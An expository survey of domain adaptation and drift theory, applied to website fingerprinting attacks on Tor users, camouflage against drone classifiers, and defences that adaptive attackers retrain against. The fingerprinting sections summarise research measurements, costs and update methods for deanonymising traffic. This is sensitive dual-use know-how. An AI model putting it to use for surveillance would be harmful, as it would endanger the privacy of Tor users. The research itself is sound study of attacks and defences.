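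In the formula from Ben-David and colleagues, the best weight for the old data is always above zero when there are fewer than K new labels. The formula therefore doesn't contain the second threshold they describe, below which a small set of old data isn't worth using.

*Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, tested the simplified formula on product reviews. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. For DVDs the estimated distance was 0.715, which puts the threshold at 3,130 labelled clothing reviews. In each comparison, the α that minimised the formula also gave a low test error, and the best α rose with the number of clothing reviews. But the experiment had at most 2,500 clothing reviews, so it approached the threshold without crossing it.

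Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, describe a simpler rule that does not require the exact weight. The developer estimates the divergence and the joint error from the labelled data. If their sum is below a constant times √(d/n), the developer pools all the examples with equal weight, and otherwise trains on the new data alone. Apart from constants, this rule never does worse than always training on the new data alone.

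### The most that one change can cost

When α is 1, A disappears from the bound. As in ordinary learning, it then takes about d/ε² labels to train a model whose error is within ε of the best in the class. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 400,000 labels, regardless of how similar the new domain is to the old one.

So at worst, a single change makes the developer start over. This follows from Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves. If a model took 400,000 labels to train, no change of domain, however cleverly chosen, can make its replacement require many more than that, as long as the same class of rules still works.

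In the worst case the old data really are worthless. *Help Me Help You* (2024) proves this for linear regression with d features. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and let ε₀ limit how much worse the best source model is on the target than the best target model. Then for any method, some pair of domains leaves an excess squared error of at least a constant times

min( dσ²/n, ε₀ )

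The proof uses a source whose labels are pure noise around zero, and a target in which each feature has a small positive or negative effect. The source sample contains no information about the signs of these effects, so more source data doesn't help. A developer can keep the old model and accept an excess error of up to ε₀, or collect enough new labels to bring dσ²/n below ε₀.

The ceiling may not hold if the change makes the task harder, because the developer may then need a richer class of rules. When a rule with nine weighted features no longer works and the replacement needs 999, d rises from 10 to 1,000 and the number of labels rises a hundredfold. The ceiling also limits only the number of labels, so a change that makes each label more expensive raises the total cost even if the number stays the same.

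A change can also remove information, which raises the lowest error that any rule can reach. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, studied this with public driving models that an operator wants to run on a particular vehicle. If the vehicle's camera has a narrower view than the model was designed for, some of what the model needs is outside the picture, and no amount of local training data can restore it. In recorded drives, when the car was turning, the point it would reach two seconds later was outside a moderately narrower image 79.7 percent of the time.

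The most important exception is repeated change, because the developer then pays again each time.

### What old examples are worth

The threshold d/A² is often far too pessimistic about old data because it relies on the divergence. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct label in both is 1 above 0.5. For threshold classifiers, ½D is 0.5, λ is 0 and d is 1, so under the simplified formula the old data should be dropped after four new labels. But a classifier's target error is never more than twice its source error, because target inputs are only twice as dense as source inputs on [0, 1], so a million old examples are roughly as useful as half a million new ones.

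Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, take this example from thresholds and build a different measure on it. A rule's excess error is its error minus the lowest error in the class. The transfer exponent ρ is the smallest number for which, with some constant C, every rule in the class satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C · (excess source error)

With ρ = 1, as in the example, the two excesses shrink in proportion. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, a rule with an excess of 1 percent on the source can have an excess of 10 percent on the target.

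When the labels are as noisy as their conditions allow and the same rule is best in both domains, the lowest excess target error that a method can guarantee is, apart from constants and logarithms,

min( (d/m)^(1/2ρ), (d/n)^(1/2) )

Without label noise, the exponents become 1/ρ and 1. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove the upper limit with a specific method, and for noisy labels they also prove that no method can do better on every pair of domains. The first term depends only on the old data and the second only on the new data. A developer who knew which term was smaller could discard the other dataset and lose at most a constant factor, which is consistent with the small benefit from mixing shown in the table.

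*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) restates the result to say that m old examples are worth about m^(1/ρ) new ones. If ρ is 1, a million old examples are worth a million new ones. They are worth ten thousand if ρ is 1.5, a thousand if it is 2 and a hundred if it is 3. This discount grows with the dataset, whereas importance weighting discounts old data by a fixed factor. If ρ is 2, four million old examples are worth only twice as much as one million.

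An exponent of 2 occurs, for example, when the density of source inputs is proportional to their distance from the correct cut, while target inputs are spread evenly. About t² of the source inputs then lie within a small distance t of the cut, compared with about t of the target inputs, so finding the cut to within t takes roughly 1/t² source examples or 1/t target examples. Transferring from the evenly spread domain to the other one loses nothing. The HΔH-divergence can't express this difference because it is the same in both directions.

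Old data can be more useful than new data. If source inputs are concentrated near the correct cut, the exponent ρ can be below 1. When ρ is one half and there is no label noise, a thousand old examples are as useful as about a million new ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe suggest that something similar happens when the source is clean laboratory data and the target is noisy field data.

All of this assumes that the same rule is best in both domains. If it isn't, the first term grows by the excess target error of the best source rule, which no amount of old data can remove. The second term doesn't change, so the bound is still no worse than the one for learning from scratch.

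The developer does not know ρ, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that comes within constant and logarithmic factors of the best rate without estimating it. The method keeps every rule whose error on the new labels is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, then chooses the one among these with the lowest error on the old data. A simpler approach is to train one model on each dataset and compare them on held-out target labels, but that comparison is only accurate to about 1/√n, or ten percentage points with 100 labels, and the model trained on old data may be much closer than that to the best achievable error. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method requires a hypothesis class fixed in advance. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) proves that when the developer must also choose the class, there are situations where no procedure can reach the rate available to someone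 who knows the distributions, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

A developer can sometimes still get more source examples, for instance by generating them in a laboratory. Suppose labels have no noise, d is 10, ρ is 1.5 and the excess error should be at most 5 percent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes d/ε = 200 target labels or d/ε^1.5, about 900, source labels. Using source labels is therefore cheaper if each costs less than about 22 percent of the price of a target label. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure for this setting that again doesn't require knowing ρ. It spends equal, growing amounts on both kinds of label and stops as soon as one of the two datasets is good enough by itself. The total cost is close to that of the cheaper option, although the procedure also needs plenty of unlabelled target inputs.

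### When the target keeps changing

Under drift, every example starts to go out of date as soon as the developer has labelled it. Suppose one labelled example arrives per step, and between steps the frequency of any set of labelled examples changes by at most Δ. A developer who trains on the n newest examples has a sampling error of about √(d/n), and because the oldest of them is n steps old, staleness adds at most about nΔ. The total is

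√(d/n) + nΔ

A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. The terms are equal when n is (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and each is then (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives a window of about 21,500 examples and terms of 2.2 percentage points each, or 4.3 in total. The total is lowest, at 4.1 points, when the window is about 13,600 examples. Extending the window to include older labelled examples makes the guarantee worse, so the developer can't get it below 4.1 points by keeping a longer archive.

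Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit the floor of order (dΔ)^(1/3) to Philip Long and say it is tight. Long's journal paper on the subject is *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999). The slightly earlier *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* had already come within a logarithmic factor of this floor. It shows that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule if Δ is at most about ε³/(d · ln(1/ε)), and that this is impossible in general if Δ exceeds a constant times ε³/d.

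The developer can only lower the floor by labelling faster, which makes Δ, the change per label, smaller. If the target changes by v per day and the developer labels r examples per day, Δ is v/r. Setting (dv/r)^(1/3) equal to ε gives

r = dv/ε³ = (d/ε²) · (v/ε)

The first factor is how much data it takes to learn the task from scratch, and the second is how many times a day the target moves by ε. In effect, the developer has to relearn the task each time the target moves that far. The table compares a single change with a drift of one percentage point per day, for d = 10 and ignoring constants.

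| Desired ε | Labels after a single change | Labels per day under drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 points | 4,000 | 800 |
| 2 points | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 1 point | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels after a single change, but eight times as many per day when the data keeps drifting, so repeated change can require more labels than any single change.

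The error floor is lower if some rule in the class is always exactly right. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied this case with a fixed distribution of inputs and a slowly changing labelling rule, which is concept shift. Their learner makes one prediction at a time and then learns whether it was right, and they ask how much the rule can change between predictions before the learner can no longer track it. Without label noise, the sampling error is about d/n instead of √(d/n), so balancing it against nΔ gives a floor of about √(dΔ). With the same d and Δ as before, the floor is 0.3 percentage points, with a window of about 3,200 examples.

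Their method picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the most recent examples and ignores older ones. It tolerates a drift of up to a constant times ε²/(d · ln(1/ε)) per step. For linear rules and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, they also prove that no method can tolerate more than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, had derived similar conditions for a changing distribution of examples.

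These results bound the change in the frequency of every possible set. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) uses the discrepancy distance instead, and its bounds are never looser than the earlier ones and sometimes much tighter.

All the windows so far depend on Δ, which a developer rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating the drift. It starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the current window with the doubled one and finds the largest difference between any rule's error rates on the two, over all rules in the class. It accepts the longer window if chance could explain the difference, and otherwise stops because the data have changed.

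Suppose the target changed abruptly 5,000 examples ago and has been stable since. If the change was large, the algorithm should stop at a window of 4,096 examples or soon after, whereas a developer who assumes a steady drift would use the wrong window. If nothing has changed, the algorithm uses at least half of the data. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the algorithm's error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. The constant is large, since the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, and the largest difference is hard to compute for many classes. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) removes the restriction to doubling the window for the simpler task of estimating how often each value in a set occurs.

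None of this describes an opponent who watches the learner and responds. Helmbold and Long let an adversary choose the whole sequence of changes, but only before the learner sees any examples. They note that other researchers had studied adversaries who can see the earlier examples.

### What makes retraining cheaper

Learning from scratch takes about d/ε² labels, ignoring constants, so a developer can use fewer labels by searching a smaller class of rules. Pretrained features are one way to do this. Suppose a network trained on other data turns each message into 50 features, and the developer trains only a linear rule on top. Then d is 51, and reaching an excess error of 5 points takes about 20,000 labels. A linear rule over 1,600 word counts would take about 640,000. The smaller class doesn't help if no rule on those 50 features does well in the new domain, because excess error is measured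 relative to the best rule in the class.

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could compensate for a moderate narrowing of a driving model's view, but only if it also changed the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. When the view was much narrower, fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost performance. The researchers cite earlier work on "surgical" fine-tuning, which picks the weights to update according to the kind of shift. Training a small set of parameters therefore saves labels only if the developer picks the right set.

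Training on local recordings closed 75 percent of what Huang and colleagues call a stability gap, but fine-tuning on small amounts of data made the model more sensitive to disturbances in its input. In their work with a full-sized vehicle, one fine-tuned model had improved on recorded data, but they withheld it after a check in which the model's decisions affected its later inputs.

A developer can manage with even fewer new labels by reusing the parts of a task that have not changed. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three digits as inputs. In the source domain, the label is the first digit minus the second, modulo 10, with occasional noise. In the target domain, it is the third digit minus the second. No selection of the inputs has the same relation to the label in both domains, so methods that look for stable features, such as those of Kostin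 and colleagues, have none to use. But both domains use the same subtraction, so a developer who knows which digits go into it can train it on old data and needs no new labels.

Even a developer who doesn't know this has only six ordered pairs of digits to try. If the digits are random, the right pair predicts the label 91 percent of the time and the others do so at most 19 percent of the time, so about ten labels are enough to identify it. Learning the same table of a hundred digit pairs from target data alone would take hundreds of labels.

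The same idea extends to tasks with several steps. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim learn three operations from source data: the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and their difference. They then chain these operations to compute greatest common divisors, which never occur as labels in the source. In their experiment, the composed model was almost as accurate as one given the correct structure. When the developer knows the structure, the error bound has one part for the reused components, which shrinks as the amount of old data grows, and one for the changed components, which shrinks as new labels are added. The developer therefore needs more new labels when more components have changed.

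If the developer doesn't know the structure, the method builds many candidate chains from the old components and uses new labels to choose among them. The number of labels needed grows with the cube of the number of components, so a chain twice as long needs about eight times as many. These results assume discrete variables and no hidden common causes, and the experiments used synthetic tasks in which the researchers knew which components were shared. If the step that produces the label has changed and no old component matches it, the developer has to learn that step from target labels alone.

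## Attackers whose target changes by itself: website fingerprinting

Website fingerprinting is an attack that uses the pattern of a person's encrypted traffic to guess which website they are visiting. Researchers have mostly studied it on Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations by sending their traffic through three relays. An internet provider, or whoever runs the first relay (the guard), can see who the user is but not where the traffic goes. They can also see how much data moves in each direction and when, and this pattern is different for a news site full of pictures than for a plain login page.

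To train a classifier, the attacker visits a list of sites, records the traffic and labels each recording with the site's name. These recordings are the source domain, and the traffic of the users under observation is the target domain. The attacker has plenty of source labels but no target labels, because which sites those users visit is what the attacker is trying to find out.

A developer whose spam filter goes out of date can sort some of the new mail by hand. An attacker can only record more of their own visits, which match the target only if the attacker's browser, connection and choice of pages resemble the user's. New recordings therefore capture changes to the websites, but they don't remove the differences between the attacker and the user.

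### What changes, and what the theory calls it

Websites change their text, pictures and advertisements. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014), Juarez, Afroz and colleagues recorded Google's German home page 40 times around Valentine's Day and found two separate groups of sizes, because some visits had loaded a holiday drawing. Browser updates change how a page loads, and connections differ in speed. Users also open several tabs at once or visit pages the attacker never recorded.

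These changes include several kinds of shift. If a redesigned site produces traffic unlike anything in the old recordings, that is covariate shift, and importance weights can't correct it because the source contains no such inputs. If the new traffic resembles the old traffic of another site, the correct label for that pattern has changed, which is concept shift. If people visit some sites more often than before but each site's traffic stays the same, that is label shift.

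### Accuracy under changed conditions

Juarez and colleagues tested classifiers on the home pages of 100 popular sites, changing one condition at a time, with at most five days between the training and test recordings. The table shows results for the classifier that usually did best. Random guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time.

| Change between training and use | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
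|---|---|---|
| A second page loads in another tab | 77.1% | 7.9% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 to the older 2.4.7 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 to 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Connection in Leuven to one in New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Connection in Singapore to one in New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

They put the losses at up to 70 percent, but seem to mean percentage points. The machines in Singapore and New York were in the same company's data centres, while the one in Leuven was on a university network, so the kind of connection probably mattered more than the distance. In a separate test of ageing, accuracy fell below 50 percent in less than ten days.

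The classical bound implies that T(h) − S(h) is at most ½D + λ. A 69-point loss of accuracy therefore means that the divergence term and the joint error must add up to at least 69 points for any hypothesis class that contains this classifier. The loss alone doesn't show which of the two terms is large.

### What it costs to keep up

Juarez and colleagues also modelled the cost of keeping a classifier accurate. For one round of training, the attacker needs

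recordings = pages × versions of each page × visits per version

Versions of the same page, such as those for different languages or browsers, differ enough to lower the classifier's accuracy. If pages change so much that the attacker needs new recordings every t days, the average daily work of updating is the work of a full round divided by t. In one ageing test, t was about 10. The attacker must also record and classify the users' traffic, which takes more work as the number of users and the number of pages they open increase.

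An attacker might record 1,000 pages in 5 versions, visiting each version of each page 40 times. A round would then take 200,000 visits, or 20,000 a day if t is 10. At 25 seconds per visit, six computers running around the clock could make them. Juarez and colleagues suggest that the upkeep could be too expensive even for attackers with large resources, but their model includes no prices, and six computers are not much of an obstacle. The number of versions is a bigger problem because every combination of conditions adds another version. Five browser versions, five kinds of connection and four languages make 100 versions of each page, which would take about 116 computers. The attacker would also have to know which versions to record.

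The update cost, like the labelling rate for a drifting target, takes the form of the data needed to learn the task once multiplied by how often the learner has to start again. The similarity is only an analogy, because Juarez and colleagues choose the number of visits from experience rather than deriving it from a VC dimension and a desired error.

### Half a year of ageing

In *Understanding and Addressing Concept Drift in Website Fingerprinting*, Shusterman, David and Oren followed 100 popular sites for 26 weeks. Two identical machines loaded every site 100 times a week. One kept the same version of Chrome and the other installed updates. Without retraining, accuracy fell from over 94 percent to around 50 percent.

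For network traffic, the classifier did not lose accuracy significantly faster on the machine with the updates than on the one without them. Shusterman and colleagues also tested 16 Chrome versions within two weeks, so that the sites had little time to change. The first update lowered accuracy by about 15 percent and the later ones by much less. They conclude that changes to the sites' content were the main cause of the decline. Their users had ordinary connections, not Tor, and in the main experiment visited only the 100 sites the classifier was trained on.

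Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, measured how classifiers' accuracy changes over time on Tor under more realistic conditions. They recorded their own visits to the sites on the attacker's list. To represent visits to other sites, they ran a guard relay and used the traffic of real Tor users, without addresses or labels. They trained each classifier once and tested it again after two and six months.

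The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall and precision. Recall is the share of visits to listed sites that the classifier identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. The calculation assumes ten visits to other sites for every visit to a listed one.

| Classifier | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 |
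| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 |

Most of the loss comes from missed visits. Over the six months, the recall of Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network from 2018, fell from 95 to 58 percent, while its precision fell only from 98.5 to 83.6 percent. Most of the alarms an attacker got from an old classifier would therefore still be right.

The decline is much slower than in 2014, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. The newer classifiers are stronger, and Shadbeh and colleagues chose less popular sites, which may change less often. The drift theory assumes that old data become less useful at a steady rate. Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy fell by about 0.06 a month at first and 0.04 a month later, which is roughly steady, but three measurements are too few to test the assumption. They also measure the loss of accuracy,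 whereas the theory's Δ measures how fast the traffic changes.

### A small change that breaks some classifiers

Robust Fingerprinting declined least over time among the classifiers in the table, but it failed almost completely when the network changed. After training on visits from Australia, it scored 0.046 on visits from Canada, while Deep Fingerprinting scored 0.939. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained on visits from both countries, the two classifiers scored 0.974 and 0.973.

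Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing data, while Robust Fingerprinting also uses timing. To check whether timing was the cause, Shadbeh and colleagues added random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between the pieces of data in the test recordings. Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from 98 to 31 percent, while Deep Fingerprinting's fell by about 3 points.

This fits the theory closely. Training on both countries produced one classifier that did well in both, so the joint error λ must be small, and the failure comes from the divergence. The divergence also depends on the hypothesis class, as in the theory. If every rule in the class ignores timing, a change in timing alone doesn't change how often any two rules disagree. Aaronson and colleagues' result on sparse rules similarly requires that the features a rule uses keep their distribution.

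A distance that ignores the hypothesis class can be misleading. In *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues compared several shifts by energy distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are. It was as high as 8.8 between two versions of the Tor software and never exceeded 2.5 between connections in different countries. Yet the Robust Fingerprinting attack did far worse after the change of country. Its F1 score fell from 89 percent on visits from Singapore, where it had trained, to 17 percent on visits from the United Kingdom. After the change of version, its score was about 63 percent.

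Some changes to Tor also hide information from the attacker. Conflux, a newer feature, splits a page's traffic between two routes to reduce congestion, and a guard sees only one of them. Shadbeh and colleagues retrained Deep Fingerprinting on split traffic from Australia, but it scored only 0.379 on traffic from Canada, compared with 0.939 before the split. For about 65 percent of the visits to listed sites, the guard saw less than half of the page's traffic. More recordings can't restore the missing traffic, so Conflux raises the lowest error that any rule can reach. The size of this effect depends on the attacker's position. An internet provider sees both routes, so it loses no information. A guard much faster than its competitors carries more of each page, and in a simulation of such a guard, the recall of Robust Fingerprinting rose from 52 to 88 percent.

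### More sites, several tabs and unfamiliar pages

An attacker may also have to choose among far more pages than in these tests. Mavroudis and Hayes (2020), in *Adaptive Traffic Fingerprinting*, tried to tell Wikipedia articles apart under ordinary web encryption, which reveals the site but not the article. The first guess was right 58 percent of the time with 500 candidate articles and 35 percent with 6,000. To include the right article about 90 percent of the time, the attack needed 3 guesses among 500 articles, 20 among 6,000 and 30 among 13,000.

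This loss occurs even when training and use match, so it is not caused by a shift. A longer list contains more pages that look alike, which raises the lowest achievable error. Zhang and colleagues' bound for many classes also gets worse as the number of classes k grows, but it matches the measurement only in direction. From 500 to 13,000 articles, its factor of k² would grow 676-fold, while the number of guesses grew tenfold.

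If users can visit any site, false alarms become a problem as well. Juarez and colleagues trained a classifier to detect visits to four popular pages. It recognised 80 percent of these visits and raised a false alarm for 2.6 percent of visits to other pages. If users visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4 percent of the alarms would be correct. If the four pages made up 3.5 percent of all visits, as in logs from a study of paid office workers, about 53 percent would be correct.

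This is exactly label shift. The rates of hits and false alarms stay the same, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often people visit the listed pages. An attacker can lower the false-alarm rate with more examples of other traffic. When Shadbeh and colleagues increased the number of these examples from 2,000 to 20,000, Deep Fingerprinting's false-alarm rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 percent at 90 percent recall. With a hundred other visits for every visit to a listed page, this raised precision from about 53 to 80 percent.

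Opening several tabs makes a recording more complex because it mixes traffic from different pages. The classifier that fell from 77 to 8 percent in 2014 had trained only on single pages. Deng and colleagues mixed recordings in both the training and the test data. They tested Robust Fingerprinting on mixed recordings made 270 days after the training data. Its F1 score was 51 percent when a fifth of the traffic overlapped and 49 percent when four fifths did, compared with 60 percent on single pages of the same age. This suggests that most of the loss in 2014 came from unfamiliar inputs and that mixed traffic is not especially hard to classify, although the two studies used different classifiers and mixed traffic in different ways.

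Real users also open pages other than the home page. When Deng and colleagues trained on home pages and tested on other pages of the same sites, the F1 score of Robust Fingerprinting fell from 89 to 45 percent. Juarez and colleagues took 100 addresses from the logs of each of three people and tested a classifier trained on popular home pages. For addresses on sites in its training data, it identified the right site 15, 16 and 1 percent of the time. In both tests, a page's correct label is still its site, but the training data contain few or no examples of the pages people open. In domain adaptation theory, this is covariate shift with poor coverage.

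### Updating with few new recordings

Mavroudis and Hayes train a network once to turn each traffic recording into a short list of numbers, so that two visits to the same page get similar numbers. The attacker classifies new traffic by comparing its numbers with those of labelled reference recordings. When a page changes, the attacker replaces that page's reference recordings and doesn't have to retrain the network.

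To simulate an extreme change, Mavroudis and Hayes trained the network on 6,000 Wikipedia articles and tested it on different ones. With 500 new articles, the first guess was right 58 percent of the time, the same as for articles from the training set. Every page needed about 90 reference recordings, so the method saves computing time but few labels. It also transferred less well to another website with a newer version of the encryption protocol. Because the experiment used new articles in place of changed pages, it doesn't show how accuracy changes over months.

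The method resembles training a simple rule on pretrained features, which in the theory requires fewer labels because d is smaller. The resemblance is loose, since a rule that compares inputs with stored examples can produce more labellings as more examples are stored, so it has no fixed VC dimension.

Shusterman and colleagues measured how well updates with fewer recordings maintain a classifier's accuracy. They compared three ways of updating it with 10 or 2 percent of the data used for full retraining, or ten or two new visits per site. With 10 percent, accuracy on network traffic stayed almost level for 26 weeks. With 2 percent it still declined, at between about an eighth and a half of the rate without any updates. In their abstract, they describe the 2 percent result more optimistically, as nearly maintaining accuracy with weekly updates. The method with the slowest decline also compares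 new traffic with labelled examples, and they trained its network with the help of extra recordings from every second week.

Weekly updates with two visits per site require 52 visits per site in half a year, compared with 2,600 for full weekly retraining. Most of the accuracy must therefore still come from the old recordings. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory allows for this when similar rules work best on the old and new data and the transfer exponent is low, but nobody has measured that exponent for web traffic. The attacker must still know which browser and connection to use for the new visits.

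### Adapting to the users' own traffic

Deng and colleagues avoid that last requirement by using the traffic under observation, which comes from the right browser and connection but has no labels. Their method, Proteus, adjusts an existing classifier by bringing the features of old and new traffic closer together, making the classifier's predictions more confident, and training it on those of its own predictions that are probably right.

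After 270 days, Proteus raised the F1 score of Robust Fingerprinting from 60 to 82 percent. On visits from the United Kingdom after training in Singapore, the score rose from 17 to 85 percent, but on unfamiliar pages of known sites only from 45 to 55 percent. For another classifier, NetCLR, Deng and colleagues also compared Proteus with updates on labelled recordings of the changed traffic:

| F1 score of NetCLR | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 270 |
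|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 67% | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Labelled recordings | 68% | 62% | 55% | 57% |
| Unlabelled traffic | 71% | 63% | 56% | 53% |
| Both | 74% | 72% | 61% | 63% |

Unlabelled traffic was about as useful as the labelled recordings for five months and less useful after that. Even with both, the classifier did not get back to its original 76 percent.

Feature alignment, the part of Proteus that the theory covers best, contributed least. Alone, it raised the 270-day score of Robust Fingerprinting from 60 to 66 percent, while each of the other two parts alone raised it to 76 or 77 percent. Those two parts work only if confident predictions are usually right, and no bound guarantees this after a shift. Alignment, too, is safe only if similar features still belong to the same site.

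Alignment also works less well when class frequencies differ between the two domains, as Zhao and colleagues proved, and one of Deng and colleagues' tests may show this. With unlabelled traffic from 100 sites, Proteus increased accuracy by a relative 30 percent, but with traffic from only 40 sites the gain was 4 percent. A lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because accuracy still rose by 12 percent with only five visits per site. Real users visit some sites far more often than others and never open most of the sites on an attacker's list. All the traffic in these experiments came from the researchers' own visits, so it is not known how much accuracy Proteus would recover on real users' traffic.

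## Defenders who change the target on purpose

In late May 2026, photographs began to show Russian military trucks in Ukraine with bold black and white stripes. Pro-Russian bloggers claimed the paint would deceive enemy drones' automatic tracking systems, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes push the vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the images the drone's classifier learned from. But he expected any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life". The drones' developers could retrain on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russian army could then switch to another pattern.

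In this case the drones' developers are the attackers who rely on a learned model, and the army that paints its trucks is the defender. Stripes change how a truck looks but not its correct label, so this is covariate shift towards inputs that the training data don't contain. Developers also make military detectors narrow on purpose. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses. The same narrowness makes a detector more likely to miss a truck in unfamiliar paint.

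### What is known about the stripes

The photographs show that the paint exists and that at least one truck has a second, swirling pattern. The claims about the paint's effect are expert opinion, and none of the experts gave detection rates for striped and plain trucks or a retraining time. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, said that Ukraine keeps adapting but declined to give specifics. According to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), Brave1 also claimed that Ukraine adapts faster than Russia, though Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying so.

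The best support comes from an older tactic, Russia's placing of tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it, though she gave no numbers.

There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Most combat drones still have a human pilot, and Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike. Defence Express, a Ukrainian outlet quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, expects the paint to make little difference to an operator, who may not even notice it through a thermal camera. According to an expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras.

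China's army also trains its troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise in which one side used decoys and the other lost more than half of its fire units. We can't tell how much the decoys contributed to those losses without a comparable exercise that had no decoys.

### Attackers who retrain

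To find out whether a defence lasts, researchers have to test it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence is in use and retrains on data produced under it. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, ran this test on a defence against spying on a shared chip. One user of the chip runs an image classifier. Another measures tiny voltage changes, which reveal roughly how many ones are in the binary form of each pixel value, and trains a model to guess from these counts what the image shows.

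The defence replaces each pixel value with another, using a fixed lookup table. The table below shows accuracies when a pixel's brightness may change by up to 90 of the 256 levels.

| Type of model | Attacker, not retrained | Attacker, retrained | Defender's classifier, original images | Defender's classifier, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 52.9% | 54.7% | 72.4% | 2.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 79.3% | 5.8% |
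| MobileNet V3 | 48.4% | 54.1% | 74.1% | 14.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 45.5% | 56.5% | 79.7% | 23.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.6% | 71.5% | 84.1% | 49.8% |

Retraining improved every attacker's accuracy, and ViT-L/16 improved the most. Etim and colleagues therefore claim no security against an adaptive attacker. The retrained VGG-19 was still well below the 63.6 percent it reaches without the defence, but an attacker may be able to recover more than this result suggests. The retraining was short, and with smaller pixel changes it even lowered VGG-19's accuracy by about three points.

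The defence reduced the accuracy of the defender's classifier far more than that of the attacker's. The table changes the number of ones in each pixel's binary value by exactly one but changes the pixel's brightness by almost the full amount allowed, so the defender's inputs shift much more than the attacker's. The defender could presumably also recover some accuracy by retraining.

These accuracies come from a software calculation on 50,000 images. Etim and colleagues measured real voltages for only nine images in this version of the attack, and the commercial cloud services they discuss don't yet let two customers share such a chip.

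In *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for internet-connected household devices. An observer can identify a device from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. Every ten seconds, the defence chooses whether to pad, split or delay the packets, add dummy traffic, or do nothing. The researchers tested it on three public traffic datasets, each with six kinds of device. The table gives the average F1 score of five attacking classifiers.

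| Collection | No defence | Attackers trained on clean traffic | Attackers also trained on defended traffic | The same attackers on a fresh random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

In two of the collections, retraining removed most or all of the protection. On CIC-IoT-2022, the retrained attackers did better than attackers on undefended traffic, probably because they had more training data. An attacker trained on the same amount of undefended traffic might have scored higher still, so the defence may have lowered retrained attackers' scores a little more than the table suggests.

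On IoT Sentinel, the defence kept about half of its protection. Worae and colleagues note that it used more varied transformations on that collection. But the attackers also had much less data to learn from, with 178 ten-second windows of defended traffic (about half an hour) compared with 4,500 in each of the other collections. With more data, they might have overcome the remaining protection.

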